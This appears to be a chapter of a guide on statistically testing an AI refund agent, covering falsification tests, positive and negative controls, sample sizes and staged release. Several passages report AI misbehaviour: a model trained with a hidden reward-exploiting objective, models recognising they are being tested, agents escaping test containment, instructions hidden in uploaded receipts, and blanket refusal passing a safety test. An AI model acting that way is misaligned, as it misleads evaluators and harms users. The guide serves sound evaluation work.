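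### Coston's test, step by step

A score may also depend on something it shouldn't. The refund agent might pay because the customer has a good case or because the customer keeps insisting. If insistent customers usually have good cases, we can't tell which from accuracy alone. Coston's falsification test was designed for this problem. It checks whether an algorithm predicts the intended outcome better than a forbidden one.

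The test applies to an algorithm that gives each person a probability. The outcome that really matters, such as whether an applicant would thrive at law school, can't be observed. The evaluator therefore chooses one or more permitted stand-ins Y₁ to Y_M, such as grades, and a forbidden outcome Z, such as race. The loss L measures how far a prediction was from what happened. The algorithm has what Coston calls loss discriminance if

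E[L(Z)] > E[L(Y_j)] for every j,

where E is the average over the population. In words, it predicts the forbidden outcome worse than every permitted one. If this fails for even one permitted outcome, the algorithm has loss indiscriminance, which is the flaw the test looks for. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside part of the data and use it to recalibrate the algorithm's scores separately for each outcome, so that a predicted 70% comes true about 70% of the time.
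2. On fresh data, calculate each person's loss for each outcome.
3. With one permitted outcome, subtract its loss from the forbidden outcome's loss for each person. With several, rank all the outcomes for each person from best predicted to worst.
4. Work out how often chance alone would make the forbidden outcome look this badly predicted. With several permitted outcomes, this means shuffling the losses within each person many times.
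5. Declare the algorithm valid on this point only if that chance, the p-value, is at most a limit α fixed beforehand. Tighten the limit when testing several algorithms or forbidden outcomes.

Coston tried this on law school records with an algorithm that used test scores and college grades to predict first-year grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. Gender was predicted worse than all three for 45.7% of people and better than all three for only 2.4%, so the algorithm passed the test for gender. Race was predicted better than all three for 91%, so the algorithm failed the test for race. A second algorithm, trained to hide race, also failed. Without the recalibration in step 1, both algorithms would have appeared to pass the test for race.

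The makeup of the data probably accounts for part of the race result. In these records, 93% of people are white, so after recalibration even an uninformative score would give everyone a 93% chance of being white. Its average loss on the logarithmic scale Coston used would be about 0.25, compared with about 0.69 for an uninformative score on first-year grades split at the median. An algorithm would have to predict grades extremely well to close that gap. Coston recalibrates partly to keep differences in how common the outcomes are from distorting the comparison, but recalibration can't remove this gap.

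There is still good reason to suspect the first algorithm. It scored a random white applicant above a random non-white one 89% of the time, a measure that doesn't depend on how many applicants are white. For first-year grades, the figure was 63%. But the second algorithm failed just as clearly, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with race. Running random scores through the procedure would show how much of that failure comes from the 93%.

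Coston treats any failure as inconclusive, for a more general reason. The procedure limits the chance that a flawed algorithm passes, but not the chance that a sound one fails, which can easily happen with too little data. Also, even if a flawed algorithm would probably fail, a failure doesn't necessarily mean the algorithm is probably flawed. In Coston's other example, COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to predict reoffending, narrowly failed a test of whether it predicted re-arrest better than race did. The p-value was 0.0255 and the limit was 0.025. If Coston hadn't tested age at the same time, the limit would have been 0.05 and COMPAS would have passed on race. After a failure, Coston recommends collecting more data and then asking whether the prediction task makes sense at all. Adjusting the algorithm until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

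The forbidden outcome works like a negative control, a case in which an effect should not appear. Economists studying a new law, for example, sometimes look for its "effect" in the years before it was passed. If they find one, something other than the law caused it. The shop can send the agent the same invalid request in two versions, one polite and one with five angry reminders. If the agent refunds the angry version more often, it is responding to insistence. An agent that refuses every request is a negative control for the test itself. It can't pay anyone, so any unauthorised refund the test records for it must be a grading error.

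### Would a flaw have shown?

A test of the right property may still be too weak to expose a false claim. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist raised this worry about an Anthropic system card, the report that a company publishes on a model's tests. Anthropic might have seen the same results even if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. To the extent that nostalgebraist trusted Anthropic's judgement that the model was safe to release, this was partly from having used the model, which suggests that the report was not convincing enough on its own.

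When testing a claim that a system cannot do something, much depends on elicitation, or how hard the testers tried to get the system to do it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. If a tester fails to get the agent to make a forbidden payment, she can't tell from that result alone whether the agent is incapable of making it or she didn't find a way to elicit it.

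The companion paper *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Two such assumptions are that elicitation was adequate and that the test tasks are valid stand-ins for the real danger. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. The proposal is still useful because a release committee can see which assumption it is relying on and ask what would show it to be wrong.

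One way to judge the elicitation is to read the failed attempts. Some will have failed for reasons that more effort could fix, such as the agent misreading an uploaded receipt or losing track of a long conversation. Others will have failed because the payment tool rejected the amount. If most failed for fixable reasons, the testers stopped too early and have barely tested the claim that the agent cannot pay more than 100 dollars.

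### Put a known flaw through the test

A positive control is a system known to have the flaw, which is tested to see whether the test detects it. The shop could make a copy of its agent with one line added to the prompt, telling it to accept late returns from customers who mention an illness. If the copy passes, the test can't detect that flaw, and the real agent's pass is no evidence that the agent is free of it. The shop can check the grader in the same way, by adding known unauthorised refunds to the records and counting how many the grader flags.

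Marks and colleagues tried this with human investigators in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It then exploited others that its training had never rewarded. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective or how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, provoking unusual behaviour and examining the model's internal workings. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

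One team is too few to show that access made the difference, since the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. But the result gives little reason to trust a report of no flaws from testers who could only chat with a model. A shop that rents its model has no better access to it than the fourth team had, but the shop can inspect its own prompt, policy and payment records, where many of the refund agent's likely flaws would be.

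Companies have also started using known failures to test the systems that monitor their agents. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents. Recorded incidents are in one respect better controls than invented ones, because nobody designed them with the test in mind. Planted flaws are limited to what somebody thought of, so a test that finds ten of them may still miss a flaw of a different type.

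It also helps if the person who plants the flaws didn't design the test. Anthropic has a team that could do this. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, written by a member of the team, describes it as a second line of defence that looks for weaknesses in the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards. In a small company, an employee from customer service could plant the flaws and tell the engineers only afterwards what they were.

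### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens the evidence because the shop's claim is about what the agent does with real customers. If the agent treats a request as part of a test, the result shows how it behaves in tests but can't establish that it behaves the same way in use.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured evaluation awareness over one experimental training run and found that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. An evaluator who measured it only at the start would have thought it negligible, so the shop has to measure the rate again for each new version.

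If the shop knows how often the agent recognises a test, it can adjust for this in the analysis. Suppose the shop runs 2,000 tasks and the agent's written reasoning mentions a test in 400 of them. If the agent pays no unauthorised refunds in those 400 and 8 in the other 1,600, the overall rate is 0.4%, but the rate among the other tasks is 0.5%, which is probably the better guide to live use. This correction is rough because the tasks that the agent recognises may also be the easier ones. The agent may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so 400 is the minimum number of tasks it recognised.

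The wider problem is that any test differs from real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that evaluations become less accurate when they cover a whole system instead of a model, and less accurate again with several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. The shop can make its tests more realistic by using real past requests, including their spelling mistakes and missing order numbers. These requests also give the agent fewer signs that it is being tested.

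When a model reaches answers by a route the test did not intend, the evaluator can sometimes block the route and repeat the task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes doing this on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web. After an improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions, Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly. The score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%, but Anthropic needed the rerun to learn that the effect was this small.

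### Checks before the first run

In its November 2026 advice, *Building strong safety evaluations*, Anthropic concedes that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. For Anthropic, a safety evaluation tests whether the model did the right thing with a given input.

In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. It would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail to help anyone in a crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. Similarly, an agent that refuses every refund would meet the shop's limit on unauthorised refunds, so the shop needs its second limit, on refused valid requests, to rule that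 agent out.

According to Ryan's account, tests should also include long conversations, since a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Developers should check AI graders against human experts, record the set-up so that others can repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. Using too few human raters can also weaken a test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* describes simulations, based on real ratings of toxicity and chatbot safety, in which capturing the range of human opinion generally took more than ten raters per item. A few raters were enough when only the majority view mattered. Refund decisions follow a written policy, so the shop can probably manage with two employees and a manager who settles their disagreements.

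For the refund test, the checks could look like this. Each has a result that would send the engineers back to repair the test.

| Check | What the shop does | Result that shows a fault in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Two employees judge each request without seeing the agent's decision | The key contradicts a decision they both reached |
| Coverage | Someone matches the requests to the clauses of the refund policy | A clause has no requests |
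| Negative control | An agent that refuses everything takes the test | The test records an unauthorised refund, or passes the agent on both limits |
| Positive control | Copies of the agent with planted flaws take the test | A flawed copy passes |
| Long conversations | One copy has a flaw that appears only after the fifth message | That copy passes |
| Grader | Someone mixes known unauthorised refunds into the records | The grader misses more than a number fixed beforehand |
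| Evaluation awareness | Someone searches the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested | The share is above a limit fixed beforehand |

The flawed copies should be tested on as many tasks as the real agent will be. A flaw that appears in 1 request in 500 would go undetected in about 82% of 100-task runs, however well the shop chose the requests.

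## Choose the number of trials and the pass mark

A run of 100 tasks usually misses a flaw that appears in 1 request in 500, so it can't show that the agent meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. To work out how many tasks the shop needs to run, we assume that the agent pays an unauthorised refund with the same probability p on every task, independently of the other tasks. The chance that a task ends without an unauthorised refund is then 1 − p, and the chance that all n tasks do is (1 − p)ⁿ.

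After n clean tasks, some values of p are still believable and others are not. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The boundary is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at that confidence level therefore requires about 3,000 tasks without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula), and 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

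The 95% means that an agent at or above the limit would pass this test at most 5% of the time. An agent that passed doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the engineers' agents usually are.

### Three outcomes for 3,000 tasks

If the test finds failures, the shop can also calculate a lower bound, which is the failure rate that would produce at least that many failures 5% of the time. Each bound below is one-sided, with 95% confidence.

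| Unauthorised refunds in 3,000 tasks | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict on "fewer than 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% | Supported |
| 1 | 0.002% | 0.16% | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.26% | Inconclusive |
| 6 | 0.09% | 0.39% | Inconclusive |
| 7 | 0.11% | 0.44% | Refuted |

The whole range lies below the limit with no failures and above it with 7 or more. With 1 to 6 failures, the range includes the limit, so the shop can't tell which side the agent is on. The two missing numbers in the shop's decision table are therefore *a* = 0 and *b* = 6.

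Two failures in 3,000 trials is weak evidence that an agent meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. The observed rate is below the limit, but an agent exactly at the limit would do at least that well 42% of the time. A result in the middle range doesn't show that the agent meets the limit either. An agent with twice the permitted rate reaches the 7 failures needed to refute the claim in only 39% of tests, and the test refutes the claim reliably (99% of the time) only for an agent at five times the limit.

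### What a pass mark of zero costs

A pass mark of zero failures protects the shop from bad agents but rejects many good ones. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 fails half as often as the claim allows, yet it completes 3,000 tasks without a failure only about 22% of the time. An agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 fails a tenth as often as the claim allows, but it passes only about 74% of the time. In about a quarter of its tests, the engineers would end up looking for a problem in an agent that meets the claim.

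The shop has to run more tasks for each failure it wants to allow. If it allowed one failure in the same 3,000 tasks, an agent exactly at the limit would pass 20% of the time. In every row below, the chance of a false pass is at most 5%.

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | An agent at 1 in 2,000 passes | An agent at 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
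| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,550 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | over 99% |

The second row looks like the best choice if the engineers believe their agent is very good. It requires 1,750 more tasks, but it lowers the chance of wrongly failing an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 26% to 8%. If the agent is only slightly better than the limit, no test of practical size will pass it reliably, so engineers who expect this would do better to improve the agent first.

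### Ten versions of one complaint

The calculation treats the tasks as independent, but engineers rarely write 3,000 separate complaints. They are more likely to write 300 templates, such as a broken parcel with a missing receipt, and have a program make 10 versions of each by changing the names, amounts and wording. An agent that mishandles one version will often mishandle the other nine.

The within-template correlation, ρ, measures how strongly outcomes go together. It is 0 if two versions of one template are no more alike in outcome than two unrelated tasks, and 1 if all versions of a template succeed or fail together. With m versions per template, n tasks are worth roughly

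n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and the effective sample is about 1,070. A clean run then gives an upper bound of about 0.28%, or 1 in 360, and the claim of 1 in 1,000 is unsupported.

Adding more versions of each template hardly helps, because 300 templates with this correlation can't give more information than 300/0.2 = 1,500 independent tasks. The shop could reach the equivalent of 3,000 independent tasks with 840 templates of 10 versions each, or with 3,000 templates used once each.

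The value of ρ is hard to estimate from a clean run, which contains no failures. The engineers can estimate it from an older version that failed more often, or from the copies with planted flaws, though failures from a different flaw may cluster differently. The formula is also only approximate here, because it comes from the variance of an average rather than from a count of zero. The most cautious choice is to set ρ to 1 and count each template as one trial, which gives a bound of 1% for 300 clean templates.

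The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026). Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. When NIST analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also allow for luck in which questions got into the test. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The refund claim is about complaints that customers haven't written yet, so the shop needs the wider interval. Running the same 300 complaints ten times each would mostly narrow the interval for benchmark accuracy.

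NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. This approach often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It is of little use when a test has no failures, because the results don't vary.

### A grader that misses failures

If the true rate of unauthorised refunds is p and the grader misses 20% of them, the shop records a rate of only 0.8p. A run with no recorded failures puts an upper bound of 0.1% on 0.8p, so the upper bound on p is 0.1%/0.8, or about 0.125%. To lower the bound on p to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,750 tasks, again with no recorded failures.

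The 20% is itself an estimate. If the shop mixed 50 known unauthorised refunds into the records and the grader missed 10, the true miss rate could be as high as 32%, and the bound on the agent's rate would rise to about 0.15%. (This combines two 95% bounds, so the confidence in the result is somewhat lower than 95%.)

If a grader wrongly flags 1 valid refund in 1,000, even a perfect agent would have a clean record in only 5% of tests, assuming every task ends in a valid refund. An employee can check the handful of flagged refunds in an hour and correct the mistakes, as long as the shop decided before the test that the employee's judgement overrides the grader's. Missed failures are much harder to find because they are among the thousands of refunds the grader approved.

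Many tests use a language model as the grader. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a free software package that can correct the grader's scores with prediction-powered inference. People label a sample of the results, and the software uses those labels to estimate how far the scores are off on average and correct the full set. The paper cites earlier work by Eyre and Madras showing that the method performs poorly with very few labels. The problem is worse for the shop because the failures it is looking for are rare. If 1 in 1,000 tasks ends in an unauthorised refund, a random sample of 200 tasks contains none 82% of the time, and its labels then can't show how often the grader misses one. Testing the grader on planted failures avoids this problem.

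The shop can avoid some grading error by checking what happened to the money. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, which includes everything the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent can tell a customer it refused a refund that it actually paid, so a program should compare the payment record with the order record. Judging whether a complaint met a vaguely worded policy clause still takes a person or a model.

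### Looking at the results more than once

The 5% risk of a false pass applies to a single test. Suppose the agent is exactly at the limit, and the engineers rerun the test on 3,000 fresh tasks every time it fails. Their chance of passing at least once in k attempts is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 23% for five attempts and 40% for ten. Small changes to the prompt between attempts don't change these probabilities unless they make the agent better.

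Extending the same test after a failure also makes it easier to pass, though it looks more innocent. Suppose the engineers run 3,000 tasks and find one failure, so they continue to 4,750, where the table above allows one. If they find a second, they continue to 6,300. Each row of the table is correct for a test size fixed in advance, but having three chances to pass raises the probability that an agent exactly at the limit passes to about 9%.

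The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the attempts. If the shop allows itself five attempts, each with a 1% risk, it needs a clean run of about 4,600 tasks to pass. If it plans to check one growing set of results three times, it could give each check a third of the 5%, and the earliest it could pass would be after a clean run of about 4,100 tasks. There are more efficient sequential designs, but they also require the shop to write down the stopping rule before it starts.

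The engineers can stop the test early if the system fails. After the seventh unauthorised refund, no later result can lower the count, so stopping saves money without changing the result.

### Eight successes in a row

Someone who uses an agent repeatedly may care more about whether it succeeds every time than about its average success rate. Anthropic uses pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all of them do. It considers pass^k especially important for customer-facing agents. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k is pᵏ. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would therefore succeed eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

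A fraudster needs the system to make only one mistake. If it grants 1 unauthorised refund in 1,000 attempts, someone who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting at least one, and a higher chance if he learns from his refusals. The shop may therefore want to limit how often one customer can request a refund.

The 43% holds only if the agent has the same 90% chance on every task. Another agent might always succeed on nine kinds of complaint in ten and always fail on the tenth. Its average is also 90%, but it completes eight attempts in a row on 90% of the complaints. The engineers can send the tenth kind to an employee, but if an agent fails at random, they can't tell which complaints to send. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers make this argument for running every task several times. They used five runs per task in a study of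 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and the models are no longer the newest.

Long streaks are difficult to estimate from a few runs. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has a 77% chance of succeeding in all of its first five trials. A team that then raises the observed rate of 100% to the power of 60 will predict that the agent always succeeds 60 times in a row, when the true chance is about 5%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) measured the error from this simple calculation on real evaluation data. With ten trials per task, its estimates of the chance of 60 straight successes were off by 12 percentage points on average. A method that first estimated how success rates vary across all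 the tasks was off by about 5. For streaks that did not exceed the number of trials, the simple calculation was more accurate on two of the three datasets. A team that cares about eight successes in a row can therefore avoid most of this error by running each task eight times.

### Where the limit comes from

The number of tasks and the pass mark are calculated from a limit on the rate, which has to be chosen on other grounds. One way to choose it is to multiply harm by volume. The shop can work back to 1 in 1,000 from the 6,000 dollars it is willing to lose in 90 days, the number of requests and the 100-dollar cap. Aviation engineers reason in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate,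 a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years. They consider the requirement reasonable because each aircraft has many such systems.

The shop can also base the limit on the error rate of whoever does the job now. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where surgeons are known to make mistakes and a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk. But the shop then has to measure its employees' error rate too. If it audits 2,000 refunds by employees and finds 4 unauthorised ones, their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%. Comparing two small rates also takes far more data than checking one rate against a fixed limit. If the agent and the employees both have a true rate of 0.2%, the shop would need about 25,000 cases from each to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the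 agent is less than 0.1 percentage points worse.

An earlier version of the agent takes less work to use as a baseline, because both versions can answer the same complaints and the engineers need to study only the tasks on which they disagree. If there are 10 such tasks and the new version is wrong on 9 of them, a result at least that bad for it would occur only about 1% of the time if the two versions were equally reliable. This is a good way to catch a change that made the agent worse, but it can't show that either version is good enough.

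The third source is cost. Suppose an employee's approval costs 1 dollar in wages per request, and an unauthorised refund costs 50 dollars on average. On these invented figures, approval saves money only if it prevents more than 1 unauthorised refund in 50 requests, so cost alone would justify a limit of 1 in 50, twenty times looser than the shop's 1 in 1,000. The committee might still prefer the stricter limit, because fraudsters would soon hear that the shop pays easily, and the rate would rise. At 50 cents a task, the 17,000-task test also costs 8,500 dollars, more than the claim allows the agent to lose in 90 days. That is worth spending only if a false fail is expensive too, or if the shop expects to use the same version for a long time.

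The right limit also depends on who acts on the output. The Princeton University researchers point out that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable if a person checks its work but inadequate if it acts alone.

El Filali and Bedar argue that engineers shouldn't be the only owners of an evaluation, because its thresholds reflect how much risk the organisation will accept. In the shop, the committee should choose the limit and how often it can tolerate a false pass, since it answers for the losses. The 5% false-pass rate is only a convention, and a committee that wants 1% needs a clean run of about 4,600 tasks. The engineers can then tell it how many tasks each choice would need and how often it would produce a false fail, and all of this has to happen before the first run.

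### What official guidance recommends

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, the first draft of its guidance on benchmark testing. The draft contains preliminary, voluntary practices for language models and agents and was open for comment until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Princeton University researchers report that NIST asks evaluators to quantify their uncertainty, recognises both the model's randomness and the choice of test items as sources of variation, and recommends qualified claims. The researchers want NIST to also make repeated runs a basic requirement, include worst-case results alongside averages, and encourage reliability thresholds for deployment like those in aircraft certification.

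More specific advice came in July from a network of public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network recommends choosing the number of test items by power analysis where possible. This means calculating how likely a test of a given size is to detect what the evaluator is looking for, much as the table of pass marks does for good agents. It also recommends:

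- several trials per item, to measure how much the model's answers vary;
- standard errors or intervals with every result;
- a check of any AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample;
- human or other baselines that are themselves statistically sound;
- separate items for adjusting the prompt and for the final test.

The Network's rule of thumb is to keep 20–30% of the items for the final test, though it concedes that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. Under this rule, the shop would have to collect 10,000 to 15,000 complaints to have 3,000 for the final test, but a few hundred besides those 3,000 are probably enough for adjusting a refund prompt. The Network's version of preregistration is stricter than most, because evaluators draft the report of results and have it reviewed and approved before they start setting up the model for testing. The shop could do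 the same by writing its report to the committee in advance, with a blank for the number of unauthorised refunds.

Neither organisation has written guidance specifically for the refund test. The International Network's guidance excludes tests of what a system tends to do, covers agents only partly, and doesn't cover how to interpret results. Most of its advice still applies, but the shop has to set the limit, the pass mark and the consequences itself.

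### Failures too rare to test for

The rule of three requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that nobody had a way to validate reliability this high in systems that rely on complex software.

Finding and fixing faults gets slower as a program improves. In one set of data, engineers tested a command and control system and repaired it after each failure. By the 130th failure, they had tested it for nearly twelve times as long as they had by the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure was less than four times as long. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The rest take longer to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about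 a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

A Bayesian calculation gives a similarly modest result. If the shop starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after 3,000 clean tasks, the probability that the next 3,000 will also be clean is only about 50%. The shop can justify a higher probability if it has good reasons to expect a low failure rate, but those reasons have to come from outside the test.

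Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal accident for every 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show that their rate is no higher. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence and proposed adding other methods, which GlobalSpec lists as accelerated testing, simulation, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies.

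Counting a more common event reduces the number of trials needed. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read from the RAND report's graph that a million miles, or 10,000 miles for each of 100 cars, would be enough to compare crash rates. He argued that crashes might be the better measure because seat belts and air bags would still stop many of them from becoming fatal. Crash rates can stand in for death rates only if driverless cars crash in roughly the same ways as human drivers. The shop could likewise count every wrong refund the agent tried to pay, including those the payment tool blocked.

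Testers can also concentrate on the difficult cases. If 1% of requests come with a forged receipt, 3,000 ordinary requests include only about 30 forgeries. Suppose the shop instead tests the agent on 1,000 forged receipts and it pays none. The agent's failure rate on forgeries is then below about 0.3%, and forgeries add less than 0.003% to the overall rate. The shop would need about 100,000 ordinary requests to get the same assurance. The conclusion depends on the 1% being right and on the test forgeries being as convincing as real ones, and it covers no other type of failure.

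Checks outside the agent can reduce the reliability it needs. If a second agent has to approve each refund and each agent is wrong once in 32 cases, multiplying the two rates suggests that both will be wrong about once in 1,000. That calculation assumes the agents fail independently. Pan and colleagues warn against it, citing experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. If the second agent shares the first one's weakness for forged receipts, it will approve the same bad refunds. The payment tool's 100-dollar cap applies even when a forged receipt fools the agent, so the shop never has to show by testing that a 10,000-dollar refund happens less than once in ten million requests.

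## Collect the evidence in stages, before and during live use

So far the shop has tested its agent mainly on stored complaints. These tests can't show what the agent does when the payment tool crashes halfway through a refund, or when a real customer argues for half an hour. Tests that cover such cases cost more, and the later ones put real money at risk. The shop should therefore start with the cheap, harmless tests and connect the agent to real payments only after it has passed them.

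| Stage | A claim it can refute | What it can't settle | In hand before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 unauthorised refunds on requests like last quarter's | Broken tools, new kinds of fraud | A pass, and proof that the test environment is isolated |
| Adversarial testing | Two testers can't get more than 100 dollars in 40 hours | How often real customers will attack | A fix for every successful attack, retested on fresh attacks |
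| Simulation with injected faults | The agent never pays twice when the payment tool times out | Bugs in the real payment tool | A pass on each type of fault |
| Trial with human users | Employees catch 9 in 10 of the agent's bad proposals | Rare failures | Instructions that employees can follow |
| Shadow running (the agent decides but does not act) | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 on this month's requests | How customers respond to the agent | Complete logs and a working off switch |
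| Limited release | Customers accept the agent's refusals as often as an employee's | Fraud that starts once word gets round | A rate within the stopping rule, and a rehearsed rollback |
| Full release under monitoring | The 90-day claim itself | How the next version will behave | |

If shadow running exposes a flaw, the engineers fix it and repeat the offline test on the new version, because the fix may have broken something that used to work.

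A model that makes things up may invent a historical fact. In an agent, the same fault may lead to a wrong refund or a false claim to have paid one, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). The institute advises evaluators to list what the system can do, what its safeguards don't cover and how serious each failure would be, and to test harder where the risk is greater. It also recommends naming some failures that are unacceptable however rarely they occur. If one turns up, the developer fixes it and retests until it is gone. The retest needs new cases, because an agent whose prompt now mentions a particular forged receipt will recognise that receipt even if it still misses other forgeries.

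For designing the whole programme there is NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft that was open for comment from 7 August to 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft describes an assessment made up of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks", meaning the things the organisation wants to measure. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names its four stages, given here with the refund agent's version of each:

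1. Articulate and organize: the committee writes down the decision it faces and the claims it depends on.
2. Define and construct: the engineers choose tests that could refute those claims.
3. Apply and measure: they run the tests.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: the committee works out which claims the results support and which nobody has tested.

According to Marks, the draft prescribes no standard list of tests, and it warns that a system tuned to do well on a benchmark may not do well in real use. This flexibility lets a vendor follow all four stages with weak tests, so a claim to have used TEVV-Athlon is not evidence that an agent is reliable.

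### Prove the isolation before attacking the agent

A test can do harm. If the engineers mistakenly run 3,000 test refunds with the live payment password, the shop pays 3,000 real refunds. Tests of dangerous abilities are riskier, because evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to find the limits of what it can do.

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for their hacking skills reached the systems of real organisations. Pan and colleagues describe agents that defeated their containment or used an open network route while the ordinary safeguards were reduced or off. They count these incidents as reliability failures because the tests went outside the conditions their designers had specified. They recommend sealed test environments, blocking all network access by default, a list of permitted targets, and a switch that stops everything. Because almost every command in a hacking test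 looks suspicious, they want the alarm to compare an action's target and purpose with what the evaluators authorised.

An engineer should test these controls before the shop lets the agent into the environment for its first adversarial run. The engineer can run a small program inside the environment that tries to contact the real payment service, the email server and an outside website. Every attempt should fail and set off an alarm, and a single connection to a live system would show that the controls don't work. The engineer should also check that the live payment service rejects the test passwords, and time how long the off switch takes. These checks cover only the routes the engineer thought of. That is probably enough for a refund agent, but a test of a model that is good at finding unexpected routes also needs someone outside the environment who watches the network and can disconnect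 it.

The Singapore guidance calls for an isolated, realistic environment with the same tools, filters and memory as the live system. The two aims conflict because the easiest way to make a test realistic is to copy the live system, including its passwords. The shop can instead copy the order database, remove the customers' names, and build a payment tool that accepts the same commands but moves no money.

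Once the agent is isolated, the testers can attack it. They might hide an instruction in an uploaded receipt, or tell the agent something false in one conversation and exploit it in the next. Engineers can usually tell from the record of a successful attack what to repair. But if 3 of 200 attacks succeed, that 1.5% isn't the failure rate for live use, because it depends on which attacks the testers chose, and ordinary customers will use the agent differently.

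### Simulated customers and broken tools

In a simulation, a language model plays the customer, and invented results replace those from the real tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, used this method to test agents that help customers with their payment cards. Each simulated customer has a goal and a writing style, and reacts to what the agent says. For every proposed change, the team writes down a falsifiable hypothesis and a criterion that the simulated results must meet. Only versions that meet it go on to an A/B test, which splits real customers between the old and new versions.

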